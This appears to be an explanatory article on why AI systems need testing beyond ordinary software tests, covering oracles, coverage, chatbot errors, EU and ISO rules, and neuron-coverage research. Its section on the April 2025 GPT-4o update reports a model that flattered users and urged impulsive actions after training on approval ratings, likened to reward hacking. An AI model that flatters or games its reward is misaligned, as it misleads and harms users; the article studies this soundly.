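# Why testing AI systems goes beyond traditional software testing

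## What does an ordinary software test check?

Software testing is the practice of examining a program, usually by running it, to find its defects and judge its quality. Most testing methods date from when people wrote every rule in a program by hand, and they rely on someone being able to state in advance what the program should do with a given input. That is harder with artificial intelligence. A language model is a program, learned from text, that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and public offices now use such models in chatbots, search tools and agents (programs in which a model takes actions, such as opening files or sending requests). A model's reply can arrive on time and in the right format but still be false, and ordinary tests will often pass it.

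### The parts of a test

A test case has an input, a run of the program, an expected result and a verdict. Suppose a benefits office gives claimants 30 days to appeal against a decision. A programmer there writes a small function that takes the date of the decision and returns the last day to appeal, or the following Monday if that day is a Sunday. The test case gives the function the date 1 March 2026 and compares the result with 31 March 2026, which the programmer found by counting days on a calendar. If the dates match, the test passes. If the programmer had typed 90 instead of 30, the function would return 30 May and the test would fail.

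This is an exact-match test, which compares the output with a stored expected value. Programmers often lay such tests out as "arrange, act, assert", which means setting up the conditions, calling the code and stating what must now be true. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found this layout in 77% of Java unit tests.

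Tests also differ in how much of the system they run. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certifies professional testers. Its introductory syllabus, *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), starts with the unit test, which runs one component in isolation, as the deadline test above does. An integration test runs components together, because parts that work alone can fail in combination. Suppose the office's database stores dates with the day first, but the function reads them with the month first. Each part passes its own unit tests, but together they turn 1 March into 3 January. System tests run the whole product, and in acceptance tests its intended users try it before release.

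A regression test is a test that teams rerun after a change to check that what worked before still works. If someone later rewrites the date code, 1 March 2026 must still give 31 March. These test suites tend to grow with every release, so teams usually automate them.

### Oracles, specifications and coverage

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test passed. For the deadline function, it is a date that somebody worked out beforehand. An oracle can also be a rule ("the deadline must be later than the decision"), a person who reads the output, or a second program that makes the same calculation. SWEBOK, a standard guide to the body of knowledge in software engineering, says the testing effort is useless unless somebody can decide whether an outcome is acceptable. An oracle for free text is much harder to find than one for a date, which takes a minute to work out.

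Expected results normally come from the specification, the written statement of what a system must do. Coverage measures how much of a program, or of its possible inputs, a test suite has exercised. Line coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes that occurred at each decision point in the code. The deadline test misses a branch because 31 March 2026 is a Tuesday, so the instruction that deals with Sundays never runs. A second test with a decision dated 6 March would run it, since thirty days later is Sunday 5 April.

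A test can run a faulty line of code without failing. Mutation testing measures this weakness. A tool plants small faults in the code, for instance by changing the 30 to a 31, and calculates the share that make some test fail. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Kimi Code, an AI coding assistant. Its developers' tests ran 93% of the lines that handle the model's output but caught only 71% of the faults planted there.

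### Built as specified, and fit for use

Testers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs where they use it.

The deadline function shows how the answers can differ. For a decision dated 6 March 2026 it returns Monday 6 April, as the specification requires. That is Easter Monday, when public offices in many countries are shut. The specification has no rule for public holidays, so every test drawn from it passes, but a claimant who brings the form in on the last day may find the office closed. A team can test every requirement, fix every defect it finds and still deliver a system that fails its users. ISTQB calls overlooking this possibility the "absence-of-defects fallacy".

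Software testers knew long before chatbots that a program can work as specified and still be useless. But in hand-written code, the problem is simple to fix once somebody spots it. The office adds a sentence about holidays to the specification, a few lines to the function and a test for Easter Monday.

### When nobody wrote the rule

Suppose the same invented office puts a chatbot on its website. A claimant asks how long they have to appeal. The true limit is 30 days, but the chatbot answers 90.

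If the deadline function had made this error, a programmer could open the file, find the 90 and correct it. The chatbot has no line of code that states the rule it follows. Training a language model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts its training text well, and whatever produces the "90" is spread through those numbers. The code that runs the model is mostly arithmetic, and it can work exactly as its programmers intended while the answer is wrong. Practically the same lines run for a true answer as for a false one, so measuring line coverage does little to show whether the answers are true.

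*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes further differences that matter to testers. A conventional program usually chooses from a limited set of outputs, whereas a large language model (LLM) can phrase one correct answer in many ways. Its reply depends on the earlier conversation as well as the latest question, and may vary even when both stay the same. Some abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, emerge during training, so testers have to run the model to confirm them because they can't do so by reading the code.

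### Three layers, and the tests that suit them

The older methods are still useful because most of an AI application is conventional code. Ma and colleagues divide such an application into three layers, each less predictable than the one outside it.

The system shell is the software around the model. In the office's chatbot, it receives the claimant's message, calls other services, retries when a connection drops and formats the reply for the screen. The prompt orchestration layer, inside the shell, assembles the prompt, the full text that the model receives: the office's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, perhaps a passage from a leaflet on appeals, and the claimant's question. The inference core is the model, along with its safety mechanisms and the settings that control how it picks each word.

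| Layer | Ordinary tests that still work | What those tests leave open |
|---|---|---|
| System shell | Unit, interface and integration tests; performance and stress tests | Requirements that nobody wrote down, as in any software |
| Prompt orchestration | Tests of the code that fills in the prompt, for example that the leaflet passage is there | Whether the finished prompt leads to a good reply |
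| Inference core | Measurements of speed, memory use and behaviour under heavy load | Whether the reply is true, fair and safe |

For the middle layer, Ma and colleagues propose keeping the aims of the old tests but changing what they measure. A conventional regression test checks that the output is the same as before. For a model that writes code, they would instead describe one task in 100 equivalent ways ("sort a list", "arrange list elements in order") and require working code at least 95% of the time, whatever its style. They would also measure coverage by the kinds of task, styles of language and levels of difficulty among the test prompts, rather than by lines of code. For the core, they consider exact comparison and code coverage unsuitable.

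Ma and colleagues base this scheme on how engineers build these applications, not on a count of the bugs that each method finds in each layer. They also note that a fault in one layer can cause a failure in another. A formatting error in the shell can corrupt the prompt and cause a sound model to give a bad reply. The chatbot's "90" might come from the model's training or from an out-of-date leaflet that the orchestration layer pasted in, so a tester who looks at one layer at a time may miss the cause.

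### Where developers put their effort

Developers mostly test the parts that ordinary tests suit. Hasan and colleagues collected test code from 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications that use them, then classified a sample of 759 tests by hand. Over 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts such as tools and workflows, while less than 5% went to the part where the model plans what to do. Prompts appeared in around 1% of the tests. DeepEval, a tool that can have one language model grade another's output, appeared in 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests.

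In the sample of 382 application tests, 1.1% is only about four tests. Ten repositories supplied roughly 70% of all the application tests, and the sample followed those proportions, so a few large projects heavily influence the percentages. A team may also evaluate its model outside the test files that the researchers searched. Still, the imbalance is far too large for sampling error to explain.

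One test that Hasan and colleagues reproduce illustrates the usual approach. It checks a function that sends text to OpenAI and gets back an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Instead of contacting OpenAI, the test uses a stored response. It passes the words "Panda emoji" to the function and checks that a result exists, that it names a model and that the list of numbers is not empty. The test would accept any non-empty list, even one unrelated to the text.

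Programmers call such a stand-in a mock, and it makes a test fast, cheap and repeatable. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocking the model so that developers can build the usual "test pyramid", with many small tests at the base and a few tests of the whole system at the top. A developer can then check that when the model's output calls for a certain tool, the surrounding code calls that tool and passes on the right information. The paper's case studies describe faster diagnosis of faults, though its evaluation is qualitative. Because a mocked test doesn't run the real model, it cannot show how that model would have answered.

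The available tools encourage the same approach. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) states that standard frameworks such as PyTest have no built-in support for checking outputs that vary or the steps an agent took to reach them.

Ordinary testing could still find many bugs in the conventional code of AI applications. Xiong and colleagues examined ten widely used agent systems and found that the developers' tests ran, on average, 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. In the code that handles the model's output, those tests caught only 34% of planted faults. Line coverage of that code ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, a research tool, to 93% in Kimi Code. The researchers then built a test generator for this kind of code and used it to find 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. But these bugs are in the software around the model, and a team could fix all of them and still have a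 chatbot that answers 90.

### A suite that passes

Consider how that answer fares in the office's own test suite, which is as invented as the office. An automated test sends the question about appeals and applies five checks to the response:

- The server reports that it handled the request successfully.
- The response is in the valid format.
- It arrives within two seconds.
- Its text is not empty.
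- The text contains no word from a list of blocked words.

The chatbot replies, "You have 90 days to appeal." Every check passes.

The checks are sensible. The suite would catch a crashed server, a garbled response, a long wait, a blank screen or an obscenity, all of which are real failures. Each check also has a clear specification and an oracle that takes almost no effort to apply, which is probably why a team would write these five first. Four of them ignore what the reply says, so they would give the same result if it were about the weather. The blocked-word check examines the text only by comparing its words with a list.

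Mutation testing can show how little the suite depends on the chatbot's answer. It usually plants faults in the code, but the same method works on the reply. Changing the reply's 90-day limit to the correct 30 days, or to 300, leaves all five verdicts the same because the suite doesn't contain the true limit. A claimant who trusts the original reply and appeals on day 60 would miss the deadline by 30 days.

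## How can an output work and still be unacceptable?

When the benefits office's chatbot told a claimant that there were 90 days to appeal, its output was functional in the narrow sense that it met the technical requirements. It arrived on time, had the right format and caused no error. Many testers use "functional" more broadly, for anything a system is supposed to do, so they would count a false answer as a functional failure too. The narrow sense is useful because it covers what the office's automated checks could detect.

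An output is acceptable if its content meets the standards that apply to its use, whether or not anyone wrote them into the specification. For instance, an answer about a legal deadline has to be true even if the specification doesn't include that requirement. An acceptable output may still not be functional, as when a correct answer arrives after the connection has timed out.

### Five ways to fall short

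Some outputs are false. In November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer whose grandmother had just died that travellers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after their journey, which its policy did not allow. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, is the source for these facts.

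Some outputs are unacceptable because they are out of date. Suppose a university moves its application deadline from 31 January to 15 January, but its chatbot keeps giving the old date. If the test suite also predates the change, an exact-match test will pass the outdated answer and would fail the correct one.

An output can also be unfair. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, mentions tools that score applications for public permits and licences. Bias in such a tool can effectively shut some groups out of public services. Every applicant may get a valid score, and the unfairness may show only when somebody compares scores across groups.

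An output can also be unacceptable because it could harm the user. Suppose a man tells a health app's chatbot that he feels well and plans to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, and the chatbot congratulates him on listening to his body. The reply may contain no false statement, but he could have a stroke if he acts on it.

Lastly, an output can mislead by omission. A customer tells her insurer's chatbot that she is going skiing off the marked runs, and asks whether her travel policy covers skiing. "Yes, it does" is true, but it misleads her if the policy excludes accidents off the marked runs.

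These categories overlap: the university's old deadline, for example, is both false and out of date. Separating them is still useful because a tester needs different information to detect each problem. The tester needs the fare policy for the airline, this year's calendar for the university, scores from many applicants for the licensing tool, some medical knowledge for the health app, and both the full policy and the customer's plans for the insurer's chatbot.

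### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large developer can run many more checks than the benefits office and still release a model whose behaviour it finds unacceptable. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of truth or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

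The problem came from how OpenAI trains its updates. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI uses signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable reply.

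OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. Training on the main signal alone favours honesty. If the two signals count equally, the honest reply averages 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5, so training favours flattery. The same happens whenever user ratings carry more than a third of the total weight.

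The update also included changes to how the model used fresher data and its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It is therefore uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

OpenAI had four kinds of check before release.

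| Check | What it involved | The April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talked with the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test tracked sycophancy |
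| A/B tests | A small number of users tried the new model, and staff compared ratings, preferences and usage | Those users seemed to like it |

The good A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because one of the measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the company had just started using as a reward signal in training. A model trained on users' approval will tend to score well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its replies are good for users.

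The safety evaluations that could stop a release dealt mainly with people who set out to do harm, but a sycophantic model can hurt someone who only wants advice. OpenAI was also measuring hallucination (plausible false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but it used the results mostly to track progress over time, and they did not directly block a launch.

Only the expert testers noticed anything. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

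OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison agreed, and wrote in *2nd May 2025* (Willison, 2025) that the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests outweigh the testers' concerns. That is easier to see in hindsight. The testers felt a vague unease but couldn't name the fault, and a company that stopped every release for that reason would release very little. But OpenAI could have looked more closely, and a few days of testing specifically for flattery might have found the problem.

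Staff watched early use of the model for two days, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that it was not behaving as intended. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first statement blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to let more users try models before release. The longer account, dated 2 May, admitted the gaps in testing and went further:

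- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the release process.
- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- Hands-on testing would count for more in the final decision, and some releases would have an "alpha" phase for volunteers.
- The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and better measure whether models follow the Model Spec.
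- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The second promise is the most important, because a test that cannot stop a release can only document the problem. OpenAI promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" where it has no exact measure, but did not state how strong such a signal must be. Its account also gives no evaluation scores or count of the testers who had doubts. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell from the account whether the new process would have stopped the April update.

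### Who decides when the specification is silent?

OpenAI wrote the standard for its model, tested the model against it and decided when the results were bad enough to withdraw the model. In the Air Canada case, an outsider judged the output unacceptable after the customer had lost money.

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the same website, and that page ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, then applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The airline refused to pay. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading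 words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

The decision contains no specification for the chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal instead applied a general rule of Canadian law that a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest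 and fees.

A routine test of whether the link in that reply worked would have passed. Finding the contradiction would require comparing the reply with the linked page.

The decision gives testers limited guidance. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, but did not say how much testing would have been enough. The decision also does not settle whether a company that tested thoroughly and still missed an error would be liable. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision does not establish that a language model was involved.

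Lawyers disagree about how much weight the case deserves. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it a milestone, though an incremental one, since earlier law had dealt with tools that people programmed in advance. The legal academic Steve Hedley, in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, but expected it to be the first of many. The principle that a company is responsible for what its website tells customers seems likely to last, however higher courts judge the reasoning.

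### The EU's duties on testing, bias and accuracy

A tribunal acts after harm has occurred, while the EU's AI Act sets duties in advance. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The second is AI that is itself a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Three of the Act's articles matter most to testers.

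The European Commission's text of *Article 9*, on risk management, requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system or has it developed) to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must also test the system before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set beforehand. Setting the thresholds first matters because a team that already has its results can always choose a pass mark that fits them.

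Suppose a company builds a system to decide benefit claims, and the system passes testing if it wrongly refuses no more than 1% of valid claims. If the office receives 50,000 valid claims a year, the system could refuse 500 people money they are entitled to and still pass. The Act does not specify an acceptable error rate, so the provider has to judge this first, and a regulator may later disagree.

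The European Commission's text of *Article 10* covers the data sets used to train, validate and test a system. Providers must examine them for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce any they find. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and suited to the place and setting where people will use the system. For systems built without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

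Checking for bias usually means knowing which group each person belongs to, which can require sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a and widened it to cover other AI systems. Organisations may use the data only if no alternative, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

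Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, so a buyer can at least compare the claim with what the system does. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but this still leaves a provider without a figure to aim for. Engineers at the aai-institute point out in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness.

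None of these three duties applies yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it that July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

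The duties would also not cover many ordinary chatbots. Annex III includes systems that decide who qualifies for public benefits, but it probably does not include a chatbot that only tells claimants how long they have to appeal, or one that explains an airline's fares. A false answer from either chatbot can still cost someone money.

### International guidance on testing AI

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have published two documents on testing AI systems. The older, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, is a technical report with guidelines mainly for testers new to AI. It came out in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In its summary of the report, ISO (2020) warns that AI-based systems can be poorly specified and may give different results from the same input. Their acceptance criteria, the conditions a system must meet to be accepted, are hard to write. The report treats the lack of a test oracle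 as the main challenge, because testers often cannot work out the expected result.

ISO (2020) includes sections on bias, side effects, how to specify ethical requirements, and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The GPT-4o update came close to reward hacking, since flattery can win a thumbs-up without helping the user. ISO (2020) also covers testing methods such as A/B testing, comparison with another version of the system, and measures of how much of a neural network a set of tests activates.

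The newer document, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, is a technical specification from November 2025 that contains both requirements and guidance. ISO (2025) describes its approach as risk-based, meaning that a team identifies what could go wrong with its system, then chooses tests that suit those risks. Much of the document explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. The final draft (ISO, 2025) adds specialist tests of data quality and of the model, and works through an example risk assessment.

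A risk-based method helps a team with limited time because it puts the effort where failure would do the most damage. But it depends on someone turning a known risk into a test. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy well before April 2025, yet the release process still had no test for it.

Part 2 was the first of the 42119 series to appear, and *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the certification company SGS, called it a first milestone. Other parts cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the assessment of systems that generate text from a prompt. The part on verification and validation was still a draft in February 2026, according to its catalogue entry (ISO, 2026). The latest review of the 2020 report closed in March 2026, and the same catalogue still lists the report as published (ISO, 2020).

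### Are these only missing requirements?

An experienced tester might object that none of this needs a new kind of testing. When the deadline function ignored Easter Monday, the office could add a rule about holidays and a test for it. On this view, the chatbot's false answer and ChatGPT's flattery also came from missing requirements, and ordinary testing will catch these faults once someone writes the requirements down.

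Some people who work with strict regulation support this view. The Johner Institute's *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software* criticises the 2020 report for saying that specifications are a special difficulty of AI because the desired output is often unknown. The institute, which advises medical device makers, expects that a manufacturer who tried this argument would run into problems. A company that sells a device to detect tumours has to state what counts as a correct detection, however it built the device. Developers sometimes say that an output cannot be specified when they have not tried to specify it.

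The objection holds for a known policy fact. Air Canada's rule was on its own website, so the requirement was hardly missing. A tester could have asked the chatbot whether a customer may apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, and failed any reply that said yes. The university's deadline and the insurer's exclusion could be tested the same way, provided someone updates the tests when the rules change. One such test proves little, because customers can word a question in many ways and a model's reply may vary, but a team that wrote twenty would have had a good chance of finding the airline's error.

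The objection is harder to sustain for sycophancy, because OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophantic behaviour before the April update. The company lacked a test to determine whether the model met that requirement.

A test for flattery is hard to write because the same words can be honest in one case and flattering in another. Suppose two people show a chatbot their business plans, one sound and one that would lose its owner's savings, and it tells each of them, "This is a strong plan, and you should go ahead." Only the second reply is flattery, but a list of banned compliments would fail both replies or pass both, so the tester has to judge the plans to tell the replies apart.

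Part of the problem can be checked with a useful, ordinary test that has a known answer. A tester can plant a fatal flaw in a plan, such as a price below cost on every sale, and check whether the reply mentions it. This works less well when someone describes a quarrel with a sister and wants to hear that the anger is justified. There may be no planted fact to find, and sensible people could disagree about how much sympathy is too much. A human or a machine has to judge such replies, and the result will depend partly on which judge is used.

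Requirements can also conflict. OpenAI wanted users to like the model's replies and also wanted the model not to flatter them. Stating both requirements doesn't settle which takes priority when users prefer flattery. Other requirements become apparent only through use. OpenAI admits that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus, because it had seen much less of that use a year earlier. This also happens with conventional software, but people use a general-purpose chatbot for almost anything, unlike a function that only calculates deadlines.

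Fairness raises a different difficulty, because the same decisions can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. Suppose a tool decides licence applications from two districts, with 100 applicants in each. In the first district 80 meet the legal conditions, and in the second 50 do. A tool that made no mistakes would approve 80 and 50. It would be fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means equal approval rates. To equalise approval rates by changing its decisions in only one district, it would have to refuse 30 qualified people in the first or approve 30 unqualified people in the second.

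A specification that requires only that "the tool must be fair" does not establish which of these tests to use. The definition of bias in ISO (2020) has the same gap, because it measures the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction", which somebody must already have chosen. Once that choice is made, the test is simple arithmetic, and the tester who objected is right that ordinary methods can do it. But lawmakers, courts or the licensing authority should decide whether the districts should have equal approval rates, and a tester who picks one of the two checks without asking them makes that decision for them.

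## Why can a list of expected answers not settle whether an AI system is right?

Suppose everyone agrees on the standard, and the benefits office only wants its chatbot to tell claimants the truth about appeals. The office still needs an oracle, meaning a way to decide whether a given reply is right. Software testers have known for decades that the obvious oracle, a list of questions with the expected answer to each, can be hard to write, and for some programs impossible.

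### Programs with no answer key

The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues consider it a bottleneck, because tools can generate test inputs automatically but something still has to judge the outputs. They trace the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978.

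In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the hardest cases in *On Testing Non-testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if an oracle is possible in theory but too difficult to use in practice. Despite the name, people can still run such a program and learn from the results, but they can't tell whether a given output is correct. Some of these programs exist to find an answer that nobody has, and others produce more output than anyone could check.

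The deadline function is testable by this standard, since anyone with a calendar can count thirty days. The chatbot is harder to test in practice, even though the office knows how long claimants have to appeal, because claimants can ask in any words, after any earlier conversation, and the chatbot can reply in any words. A caseworker could judge one reply in seconds but could not judge every reply, and a stored list of expected answers is a poor substitute for the caseworker's judgment.

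Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how they approached the problem. In 317, the oracle came from a formal specification, and in 245 it came from other material, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 used implicit oracles, which catch only obvious faults such as crashes. The other 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle. Most of the office's five checks are implicit oracles, which is why "You have 90 days to appeal" passed them.

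### The trouble with matching "30 days"

To describe how an oracle can go wrong, Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right verdict. A practical oracle D is sound if everything it passes is right. It is complete if it passes everything that is right. For any behaviour *a*:

- Soundness: D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*)
- Completeness: G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*)

If the office stores "30 days" as the expected answer, an exact-match test passes only that exact reply, while a looser test passes any reply that contains it.

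| Reply | Is it right? | Identical to "30 days"? | Contains "30 days"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| You have 30 days to appeal | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Thirty days | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| 30 days, after paying a fee | No, there is no fee | Fail | Pass |
| 30 days from when the letter reaches you | No, the period starts on the date of the decision | Fail | Pass |
| Not 30 days but 90 | No | Fail | Pass |

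The exact-match test is sound here but far from complete, since it rejects two of the three correct replies. The looser test still rejects "Thirty days" and accepts all three wrong replies. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the rejection of a correct result a false alarm and the acceptance of a wrong one a miss. It treats oracles as heuristics, which are useful but sometimes lead a tester to the wrong decision. At the benefits office, a false alarm wastes a tester's time, while a miss could lead a claimant to lose the chance to appeal if the chatbot mentions a fee the claimant can't afford.

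Patching the rule to accept "thirty" works quite well, because there are only so many ways to write a number. Patching it to reject "fee" helps much less. A reply could also invent a form or a penalty for losing, or name an office that closed years ago, and nobody can list every false thing it might add.

Some replies are hard even for a person to judge. "About a month" is close to the truth, but a claimant with a decision dated 1 March who counts one month will appeal on 1 April, a day late. The reply is good enough for someone who is curious but wrong for someone who plans to appeal on the last day. The office has to decide whether to accept the reply, and the stored answer doesn't settle that.

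A better solution is to add "Reply with the number of days only" to the question, so that an exact-match test works well. Many standard tests of language models use multiple-choice questions or very short answers for the same reason. But a model that gives the right number on request may still wrongly mention a fee when it answers a claimant's ordinary question with a whole paragraph. The office could instead have a person or a second language model compare each full reply with the rule, but the office would then need to know how reliable that judge is.

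### Counting neurons instead of lines

Line coverage gives little assurance either, because all the code around a trained model can run, as it did for the chatbot's "90", without revealing much about what the model has learned. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *DeepXplore* with neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units called neurons. Language models are neural networks too. For most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. One picture could therefore give full line coverage of a self-driving car's vision system.

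They proposed a replacement, neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that tests activate, depends heavily on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 reduces the number that count as activated from four to one, and coverage from 67% to 17%.

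The DeepXplore tool altered images so that they activated new neurons and made similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly steered left for a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the picture slightly.

The errors were real, but neuron coverage may not be what exposed them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults reported in such work were more likely found by searching for inputs that fool a network. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also raised doubts about coverage.

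Harel-Canada and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They modified two standard methods of fooling a network to also raise neuron coverage, and generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks. If neuron coverage were a good guide, suites with higher coverage should have exposed more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link, and 33 showed a negative one. Suites with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. The researchers warned against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they did not call it useless.

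A likely reason is that a neuron is not much like a line of code. A network's errors usually come from many neurons acting together, so a test suite can activate every neuron and still leave nearly all the combinations untried.

Nearly all of this work used images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tried seven coverage measures on five language models. Any new text raises coverage a little, so they compared texts that caused errors with texts that only contained random noise. The error-causing texts added just 0.32% more coverage, which makes the measures almost useless for finding errors. The measures were better at telling varied test suites from repetitive ones, succeeding in 26 of 33 set-ups for one kind of variety and 30 of 33 for another. Using coverage to guide test creation produced slightly more inputs that fooled the models, and the paper gives the gain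 as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another.

The study covers model families such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest models. The measures also take more computation on larger models. Computing them requires access to the model's neurons, which an office that rents its chatbot from a supplier probably won't have.

### What came after neuron coverage

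A leading successor is Neural Coverage (NLC), from 2023, which has no threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found a basic flaw in it: running more tests can lower the measured coverage. NLC uses variance as its measure of spread. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

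NLC's designers had proposed counting only the tests that raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the tests with ±5 run first and 100 if the tests with ±10 run first. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when it has tested enough.

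Other measures are based on the inputs. Surprise coverage compares the network's response to a test with its responses to the training data. Input domain coverage reduces the inputs to a smaller set of features and measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. It needs no access to the neurons, and Kim and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with finding faults.

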